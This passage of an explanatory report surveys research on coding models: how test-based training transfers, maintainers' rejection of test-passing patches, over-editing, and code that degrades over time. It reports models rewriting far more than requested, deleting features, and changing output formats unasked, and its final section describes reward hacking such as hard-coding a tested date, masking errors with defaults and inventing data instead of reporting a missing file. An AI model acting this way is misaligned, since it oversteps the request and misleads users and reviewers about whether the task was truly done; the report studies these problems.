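The model got all the material in one prompt and answered once, without a harness. The researchers graded the answer with Django's own tests. To test less similar tasks, they also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows each model's change from its starting model, in percentage points.

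| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
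| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. Many of the changes are too small to mean much, since each model answered each question only once. The pattern across tasks is clearer, with six of the seven models getting slightly better at generation, while six got worse at completion and at repair. The drop in repair is surprising because these models had been trained to fix bugs.

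Some of the decline came from formatting errors. SWE-agent-LM-7B wrapped its methods in the tags that its usual harness expects. The grading program couldn't read them, and the model's generation score fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. Across all seven models, formatting errors of this kind caused 47.2% of the cases in which a model failed a task it used to get right. The other 52.8% came from ordinary mistakes, such as code that ran but gave the wrong result.

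A follow-up experiment suggests what the training had taught. Shibaev and colleagues put both SWE-agent models and their untrained counterparts into the SWE-agent harness and gave them ten steps to write a missing method. The untrained 32B model (one with 32 billion parameters) succeeded 8.6% of the time and the trained one 39.6%. For the 7B pair, the figures were 0% and 24.5%. So the trained models were much better at this task inside the harness, even though it wasn't the task they had trained on. But when the trained 32B model had 75 steps, it reached 63.5%, about the same as either 32B model managed with no harness at all. It had apparently learned to operate the harness, and not to write better methods. (The researchers did not give the untrained model 75 steps, so it might have caught up.)

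Shibaev and colleagues read this as more evidence that the gains do not transfer. Still, a model that can work effectively in a harness is an improvement for someone who uses a coding agent, though someone who uses the same model to complete half-written methods in an editor would be worse off.

The researchers also ran a controlled experiment, using supervised fine-tuning to train two Qwen models on one Django task at a time. All six of the resulting models improved on the task they had practised, but 13 of their 18 scores on other tasks fell. Training the 32B model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8. The training caused these scores to fall in absolute terms, but it consisted of imitating a few thousand examples in a single format, not reinforcement learning from tests.

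The largest commercial models fared better. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on all three Django tasks by 8 to 18 points. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on completion but scored 7 points lower on repair (61.0% against 68.0%). With 359 problems, chance would often produce differences of up to about 7 points, and successive Gemini models differ in too many ways to identify a cause. Shibaev and colleagues accept that recent models from the big developers have improved in many kinds of coding, but they object to claims of general ability based on one or two scores.

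### A model trained by reinforcement learning, tested on six outside benchmarks

In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI reported much better transfer. They used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model went once through 1,700 tasks written by experts, of which 1,000 required a change to a real repository and 700 required a job on the command line. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged.

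The reward combined partial credit with a strict condition:

reward = requested checks passed / all requested checks, if every pass-to-pass test passes; otherwise 0

Suppose that four attempts at a task with 12 requested checks meet 3, 6, 9 and all 12 of them, but the last one also breaks a feature that used to work. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, and their advantages are −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 and −1.34. The attempt that did everything requested gets the strongest push downwards, because it caused a regression. (Command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is just the share of checks passed.)

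The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks that the researchers tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
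| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

In DeepSWE, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview model, models add new features in 91 repositories. The Terminal-Bench series consists of command-line tasks, and in SWE-Marathon models build complete systems that take hours to finish. Four of the six benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its training tasks, and the researchers found no overlap with any of them. Contamination of the original model is also unlikely to explain the gains, because it would have raised the scores both before and after training.

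The samples are small. Half of the intervals include zero, and the rise on SWE-Marathon comes from completing five tasks instead of one. The pooled result is more certain, with an average gain of 7 points (interval 3 to 11) across the five independent sets of tasks (Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3). But almost every score comes from a single run, and two of the starting scores come from outside organisations. Such scores can differ by several points. On DeepSWE, the original model scored 26.5% in the researchers' own run, compared with the published 31.0%. They did not rerun the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so some of the 14.6-point gain there may reflect a difference in set-up.

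Mehta and colleagues also compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks. Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE came close, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification said and passed every test. Another task was to stop a website's pages from jumping around as they loaded, without removing anything visible. The original model solved part of the problem by deleting two components and then judged the deletion harmless, while the trained model first noted what had to stay.

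That second habit is relevant to the complaint that coding models destroy things nobody asked them to touch. Test-based training seems to have reduced such damage here, because an attempt that broke a protected feature earned no reward. The reward would not have discouraged the 90-line rewrite of the leap-year module, though, as long as the rewrite broke no tests.

The comparison is also selective, because the researchers focused on tasks that the original model had failed and the trained one had passed. The trained model necessarily looks better on these tasks, though the original might have solved some of them on a second try. Tasks that only the original model passed might have revealed bad habits that training had introduced.

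Surge AI sells training data written by human experts, and all three researchers work there, so the company profits if such data proves worth buying. The researchers did not train a second copy of the model on free tasks collected from public repositories, so the study shows that Surge's tasks and reward worked, but not that they worked better than cheaper ones would have. All six benchmarks also resemble the training tasks in that the model gets a full specification, works alone, and faces an automatic check at the end, while users bring a much wider mix of requests.

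### Why the two studies disagree

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different situations. Shibaev and colleagues gave their models a single prompt and no harness, except in one follow-up experiment. Mehta and colleagues always used a harness. If training mostly teaches a model to complete tasks inside a harness, the Surge model would improve on all six benchmarks and the SWE-bench models would improve little on single prompts, which is what happened. The follow-up experiment, which used the SWE-agent harness, also fits this explanation.

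The models' starting points also differed. The 32B Qwen2.5-Coder model resolved 7% of SWE-bench Verified before its training, so it still had to learn how to act as an agent. Kimi K2.7 Code could already do that, and its remaining failures were mostly oversights at the end of long jobs. Small models also seem less able to learn one format without losing another. SWE-agent-LM-7B and SWE-agent-LM-32B had similar training, but only the 7B model lost the ability to answer a plain request for a method.

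The models' training methods also differed. Shibaev and colleagues describe their seven models as fine-tuned on recorded solutions, whereas the Surge model learned only from its own attempts. According to Mehta and colleagues, however, one of the seven, DeepSWE-Preview, was trained by reinforcement learning alone. It is the only one of the seven that improved on more tasks than it got worse on, and its largest loss was 0.9 points. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning harms performance on other tasks less than imitation does, but DeepSWE-Preview is a single case and also started from a different, newer base model.

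None of the experiments here trained one model both ways on the same coding tasks and then tested both versions with and without a harness. That comparison would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes models forget

Reinforcement learning probably disturbs other skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to reproduce somebody else's solution token by token. If the recorded repair of the leap-year bug uses an unusual layout and an unfamiliar way of calling tools, the model has to copy those too. The tokens it found least likely produce the largest corrections, even though its own version might have worked just as well. Reinforcement learning can only make the model more or less likely to do things it already sometimes does, so it tends to change the model less.

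Research outside coding agents mostly supports this. Huan and colleagues, cited by Mehta and colleagues, trained models on the same mathematics problems by both methods and found that reinforcement learning carried over better to other subjects. Chu and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning handled new variants of rules and images, while those trained by imitation had memorised the old ones. Surge's earlier work also found transfer into programming, with a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rising from 20.5% to 26.3% after training on long office tasks that involved no software engineering.

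Training that disturbs other skills less can still weaken them. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 14 small open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in programming, mathematics, law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 3.57 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 1.48 in the others, but results varied widely. Outside their training subjects, nine of the 14 got worse and the median change was a loss of about 2 points, though one model gained 46 points and another lost 28. Six of the 14 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on.

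Because those models came from different groups that used different training methods, Hu, Zhu and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained a single model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 40,000 programming problems. It gained 4.21 points on coding benchmarks and lost 1.08 on everything else, a small drop but more than chance would explain. Skills transferred fairly well between programming and mathematics, which both proceed by exact steps, but not from either to questions about law or medicine.

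The loss of about one point was mild and appeared in a model far smaller than anything programmers use for daily work. Reflection's much larger Beam model maintained its science scores while training only on software engineering. These benchmarks do not test the skills at issue in the complaint, such as noticing that a request is ambiguous.

### Whether the training adds ability or concentrates it

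Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning gives a model. Yue and colleagues, whose work Mehta and colleagues summarise, argue that much of the gain on reasoning tasks comes from making the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug one time in ten. In 64 tries, it has a 99.9% chance of fixing the bug at least once. If training raises its success rate to eight times in ten, its first-try score goes up eightfold, even though it could already fix the bug before training.

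That is still a large improvement for a programmer who reads only the first answer, so the argument does not count against the training's usefulness. But it suggests that if reinforcement learning mainly strengthens skills a model already has, it will make the model more reliable at tasks it sometimes solves and do little for skills it didn't learn in pre-training. Concentrating on approaches that pass tests may also be a drawback, because the model will less often try others, such as asking the user a question.

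The Surge study does not establish whether training gave the model new abilities. The original model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 and the trained one solved five, but a model with a 2% chance on every task would also score zero on a single run about a quarter of the time. To show that training had added something, the researchers would have had to let the original model try each task many times. They conclude that the original model largely had the necessary knowledge and that it learned "a way of finishing work", which is close to the interpretation of Yue and colleagues.

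### What OpenAI neglected in GPT-5.2

The clearest admission by an AI company that it neglected one of its models' skills concerns prose. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's writing unwieldy and harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, an older model. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Altman defended that decision but added that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

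If the users were right, writing got worse in absolute terms while coding improved. That is not a decline in programming, although programmers do have to read a model's explanations of changes and its pull request descriptions. The only evidence is users' impressions and an executive's agreement with them, without any measurement of the two models' writing.

The technology site Futurism responded to the remark by asking whether frontier models can keep excelling at everything. Altman blamed "limited bandwidth", meaning that OpenAI had too little effort to spare for writing, and did not say that reinforcement learning on code had damaged it. A developer can restore a neglected skill by working on it and still keep the gains in coding, but if the coding training itself does the damage, extra work on writing would have to counteract it with every release. Altman expected the easier case, saying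 that later versions of GPT-5 would hopefully write much better than GPT-4.5 had.

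## Code that passes the tests but that reviewers reject

Every coding score compared so far came from running tests. In most software projects, a change must also be approved by a maintainer, who looks after the code and decides what to merge (make part of the project). Maintainers also care about qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed the tests.

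### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would, and METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. They gave a main reason for each rejection. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

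The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest were close to acceptable, since the reviewers estimated that the average human patch was about 90% of the way to being mergeable. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

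After the adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human ones.

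Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and others broke code elsewhere in the project, faults that the tests had missed. A third group worked, but the maintainers found the code verbose or out of line with the project's standards. The gap between passing tests and being accepted therefore reflects incomplete tests as well as poor style, and it could arise without any model gaming the tests.

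The gap also ranged from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

Each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor would revise the patch after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

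The analysis also assumes that no maintainer would have merged a patch that failed the tests. In a small check, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit of problems that o3 struggled with found many more tests that reject correct solutions. If such tests were common in the three projects too, the true acceptance rate would be somewhat higher.

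### Whether acceptance rose from one model to the next

Maintainers accepted more patches from newer Claude models, so there was no absolute decline among them. According to METR, acceptance rose a lot from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although reviewers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance, but many of its attempts improved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was an exception, with much weaker code quality than the Claude models.

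METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
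| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. METR trusts them only as evidence that the time horizon is much longer when measured by tests than by maintainers' decisions.

The trend over time is less certain. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

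The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* looks only at the merge rates and disputes the gently rising line that METR drew through them. Five models are too few to settle the question. The data fit either a steady rise or a single jump after Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed by no clear progress, and neither is a decline.

A widening gap between the number of patches that pass the tests and the number that maintainers accept would not show that passing code had become worse. Suppose the quality of passing patches had stayed the same, and maintainers had always accepted half of them. As the number of passing patches rose from 30 to 63, the number accepted would have risen from 15 to about 32. The gap would have grown from 15 patches to 31, and it would also have widened in percentage points.

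### Rewriting more than the bug requires

Over-editing, or changing more of the existing code than the request needs, is among the easiest reviewer complaints to measure. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Models Edit Too Much*. A Python function had an off-by-one error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types and handled missing values. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

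Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python problems with known solutions from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They planted one or two small faults in each solution, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and kept only the versions that failed the tests. Because they had planted the faults, they knew the smallest repair for each version, which in half the cases changed a single token.

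They defined the distance d between two versions of a function as the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess edit is then

excess = d(model's repair, faulty code) − d(smallest repair, faulty code)

Suppose the faulty function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. If a model makes that replacement but also adds 50 tokens, its repair has a distance of 51/150, or 0.34, so the excess is 0.33. Zhu and colleagues calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests, because a model that changes nothing would otherwise look ideal.

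The measure matches programmers' judgments well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it was the one with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a large excess, a reviewer judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were legitimate alternative fixes.

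Results varied widely across the 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, each with and without extended reasoning, had the highest pass rates, 90.0 to 91.8%, and the smallest excess, 0.060 to 0.079. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning repaired 82.3% of the functions but had an excess of 0.299. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the largest excess, 0.438, and a pass rate of 71.3%. Neither more reasoning nor larger model size consistently helped. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models, for example, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

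The researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five models to find out what the largest edits consisted of. About 64% added defensive code such as input checks and fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of repairing the existing solution. More than a third changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one task, a program wrote processor measurements to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted faults but also changed the output to a single JSON array. The tests passed, but any program that read the file line by line would presumably have stopped working.

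A short instruction reduced over-editing. The standard request ended "Fix and complete my function", which may itself have invited additions. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in all 50 settings, and the average pass rate rose by 2.3 points. So the models could make smaller repairs, and had over-edited by default rather than because a correct answer required it. Adding the instruction is easy for a programmer, but it is only a partial remedy, since two-thirds of the excess remained.

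### Whether code became less idiomatic as it became more correct

Some programmers say that as successive models wrote more correct code, the code also became less idiomatic, or less like what an experienced programmer would write in that language. By their account, the original GPT-4 wrote clear, short functions that often failed, while models from 2025 write functions that nearly always work but repeatedly check their inputs and handle situations that can never arise.

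Test-based training could plausibly explain the superfluous checks. In the leap-year function, a model can lose the whole reward by omitting a necessary check, but if there is no length penalty, it loses nothing by also checking that the month lies between 1 and 12. Since the model can't see the hidden tests, the reward favors including both checks.

Zhu and colleagues gave several generations of models the same tasks, so their results partly test the claim. The table shows three model series without extended reasoning (GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting). Added complexity is how much more branching and nesting a model's repair has than the smallest repair.

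| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Excess edit | Added complexity | Excess edit when asked to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.8 | 0.310 | 1.30 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8 | 0.397 | 2.88 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0 | 0.327 | 1.56 | 0.285 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8 | 0.299 | 0.79 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 0.278 | 1.09 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 0.151 | 0.72 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8 | 0.101 | 0.25 | 0.066 |
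| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0 | 0.201 | 0.80 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 80.2 | 0.235 | 1.22 | 0.147 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 0.275 | 1.22 | 0.210 |

Some models got worse at this particular job in absolute terms from one version to the next. GPT-5 made larger edits than GPT-4.1 and added more than twice as much complexity, without passing more tasks, although GPT-5.5 later reversed this decline. DeepSeek's excess rose with each version. The Claude Sonnet models improved, passing more tasks each time while their excess fell by nearly two-thirds over the series.

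Greater correctness evidently does not require bulkier code. RLVR alone cannot determine whether code becomes bulkier, since Willison recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic both spent most of 2025 applying it to code, yet their results on this measure were opposite. It is unknown what else the two companies did differently. The comparison is also a limited test of the broader claim because it measures changes to existing functions rather than idiom itself, leaves out the original GPT-4, and includes only one answer from each model for each task.

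### Training a model to make small repairs

Later experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closer to the question of cause, because they trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways on the same task. They planted between one and ten faults in each of 4,141 programs and compared four methods:

- SFT, in which the model imitated the smallest repairs;
- filtered SFT, in which the model produced eight repairs of its own per program and imitated the three smallest that passed;
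- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, here to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest;
- reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per program.

During reinforcement learning, a passing repair received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed one received −0.2. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore received 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.35 received −0.25, less than a failure. Like a steep line penalty for the leap-year bug, this reward would penalize repairs that need to be large, but here the researchers knew that every fault had a tiny repair.

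They then tested the models on 20 kinds of fault that had not appeared in training, and on LiveCodeBench to check whether other coding skills had got worse.

| Method | Familiar faults repaired (%) | New kinds of fault repaired (%) | Excess edit on new kinds | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2 | 45.8 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Filtered SFT | 78.2 | 78.0 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
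| DPO | 75.2 | 78.7 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 78.2 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to undo the faults it had trained on, but the model then failed on more than half of the new ones and lost much of its general skill. Reinforcement learning taught it to make small changes, a habit that carried over to new faults and did not lower its LiveCodeBench score. The studies of transfer did not compare the two methods on the same coding tasks. This comparison does, though without a harness, and it supports the view that reinforcement learning disturbs other skills less than SFT does.

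The habit of making smaller edits also carried over to another language, Java. On real bugs from the Defects4J collection, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of changed tokens from 51.9 to 35.3. However, the model repaired only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training, so this result is based on few successful repairs.

When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model repaired 73.5% of the new faults, with an excess of 0.189, nearly four times as large as with the full reward. Rewarding correctness alone evidently did not train the model to keep its edits small. But the comparison does not include the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether correctness-only training made over-editing worse or left it unchanged. The closest figure for the untrained model is an excess of 0.089, on a version of the test with one fault per program. The models trained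 by filtered SFT and reinforcement learning also had only about half their usual excess on that version, so the difference between 0.089 and 0.189 is weak evidence that correctness-only training increased over-editing.

### Which parts of a larger patch are needed

Ten-line functions are far from everyday work on whole projects. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Microsoft researchers Goel, Steenhoek and Hu studied agents in complete repositories. They collected 7,660 successful runs by 18 recent models in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on the feature-building benchmark DeepSWE.

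The researchers divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then removed one block at a time and ran the benchmark's tests again. A block counted as needed only if the tests failed without it. In their example, a function should return nothing when it receives an empty date but raises an error instead. An agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The tests fail only when the fix is removed, so one block in four is needed.

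The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who had originally solved the problem. In program code alone, the median model changed only 0.86 times as many lines as the developers. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the agents' extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many reviewers would welcome. Goel and colleagues checked whether the added tests were useful by planting small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

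The researchers also split the developers' own patches into blocks and tested them the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, four did not differ significantly, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, where most of the extra edits were program code, agents and developers were about equal, at 79.7% and 78.5%.

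This method can miss the kind of over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured. If a model rewrites 90 consecutive lines to fix the leap-year bug, the whole rewrite counts as needed, because it is a single block and removing it brings back the bug. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one code block, so they scored 100% automatically. The ranking of models barely changed when the researchers excluded these patches, and the modest line counts suggest that wholesale rewrites were not typical. Still, the two studies are compatible, because a model may add few separate pieces of unneeded code and yet make its repairs larger than necessary.

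Memorization may also have helped the agents, since OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified. A model that has memorized the original fix has a good chance of writing one that is just as compact. This could be one reason the agents did better compared with developers on that benchmark than on DeepSWE.

### How a stricter check reverses the result

The agents' lead on SWE-bench Verified depends on which code counts as needed. Tests do not check everything a fix is supposed to do, and judged by the tests alone, a third of the developers' code blocks were unneeded. For a stricter check, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the code in each apparently unneeded block. They ran these scripts on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's version.

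The researchers reclassified the block as needed if the developer's version behaved like the full patch, because the block then did something that the developer's fix also did. They left it classified as unneeded if it made no difference to any script, or if the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, since the agent had then changed the program's behaviour in a way the developer had not.

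This check found that 84% of the developers' blocks it examined were needed, but only 35% of the agents'. The average share of needed code rose from 86.4% to 97.0% for developers and from 88.7% to 92.5% for agents, so the agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. After the check, twelve models were significantly worse than developers, and none was better.

The stricter rule favours developers by design. A developer's block that changes what the program does always matches the developer's version, because it is part of that version, while an agent's block has to match a decision somebody else made. When Goel and colleagues counted every block that changed the program's behaviour as needed, the agents were 0.8 points ahead again.

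Of the agents' code blocks that were not needed to pass the tests, 45% changed behaviour in a way that the developer's patch did not, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. A reviewer has to examine each of these changes. Some might be improvements, but Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge them.

### Whether models that solve more tasks write more unneeded code

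If training on tests makes models over-edit, the models with the highest resolve rates might also write the most unneeded code. Goel and colleagues ranked models by resolve rate and by the share of their code that was needed, then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero for 18 models. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for differences in which tasks each model had solved.

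Comparing successive models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. The last column of the table compares each model's share of needed code on DeepSWE with the average of all models on the same tasks.

| Model | DeepSWE tasks solved (%) | Needed code compared with average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6 | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | −1.1 |
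| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.6 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.1 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.1 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.5 | −4.9 |

The Opus series fits the complaint best. Opus 5.5 solved many more tasks than Opus 4.8 but left more unneeded code, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini Flash showed the same pattern, while GPT Sol stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet improved on both measures, as it did in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

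None of this shows that test-based training caused the differences, because Goel and colleagues did not train any models. The 18 they compared differ in size, data, age and every stage of training, and several come from the same family, so they provide less independent evidence than 18 unrelated models would. The correlation could arise because reinforcement learning rewards cautious extra code, or equally because developers deliberately taught their strongest models to guard against unusual inputs.

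The study also leaves out unsuccessful runs, so it can't show whether attempts with unneeded code passed more often than others. If they did, test-based training would favour such code.

The results rule out some other explanations for the unneeded code. The agents wrote 83% of it while building the fix and only 4% while exploring or debugging, so it was not mainly leftover code they had forgotten to remove. The harness also made little difference. For the three models tested in both harnesses on the same tasks, the average share of needed code was 92.6% in Claude Code and 92.3% in Copilot CLI.

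Removing unneeded code after the model had written it worked only in part. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of their own patches and drop any part they couldn't justify, the models found 36% of the unneeded blocks, but about a third of what they dropped was needed. Automatic pruning with the tests available to the agent removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but 11% of the pruned patches no longer solved the task. The researchers recommend addressing the problem in training, for example by deleting unneeded code from recorded solutions before models are trained to imitate them.

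### Code that the agent has to extend itself

A single patch to a mature project reveals little about how messy code affects later work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this with 36 problems that have 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the requirements change and the agent has to extend its own earlier code. The specifications leave the internal structure to the agent, so a poor choice early on can make later steps harder.

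None of the 15 agents solved any problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Their code also deteriorated as they worked. Complexity became more concentrated in parts of the program (structural erosion) in 77% of the runs, and redundant code increased in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also deteriorated over time, but less often and to a smaller degree.

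The comparison with human code is only approximate, because open-source projects involve different problems and their maintainers can reject or clean up poor changes, while the agents worked from changing specifications alone. The comparison also doesn't show that newer models write worse code than older ones. It fits better with the explanation that benchmarks and training neglect code quality, since a task that ends when the tests run doesn't reward a model for making its code easy to extend.

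Instructions had a more limited effect in *SlopCodeBench* than in the repair study by Zhu and colleagues. Explicit guidance on quality reduced the initial verbosity and erosion of the agents' code by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated just as fast as it did without the guidance.

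## Passing the tests without doing the task

Patches that maintainers rejected only for being verbose still fixed the bug, but a model that hacks its reward passes the tests without doing the task. The user may not find out until much later. When reward hacking raises benchmark scores, it widens the gap between those scores and the model's usefulness. If a newer model does it more often than its predecessor in ordinary work, that is an absolute decline.

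### What it looks like and how training can teach it

Suppose a project's only test for the leap-year bug checks that the library reads 29 February 2028 correctly. A model can pass it with code that recognises this one date and returns the expected answer, leaving the bug in place for every other leap year. If the test checks only that the program doesn't crash, the model can catch the error and substitute a default date, which gives wrong dates to any program that uses the library. And if the program needs a data file that doesn't exist, the model can make up plausible records instead of reporting the missing file, as a careful colleague would. In all three cases the program runs and the user sees no sign of a problem.

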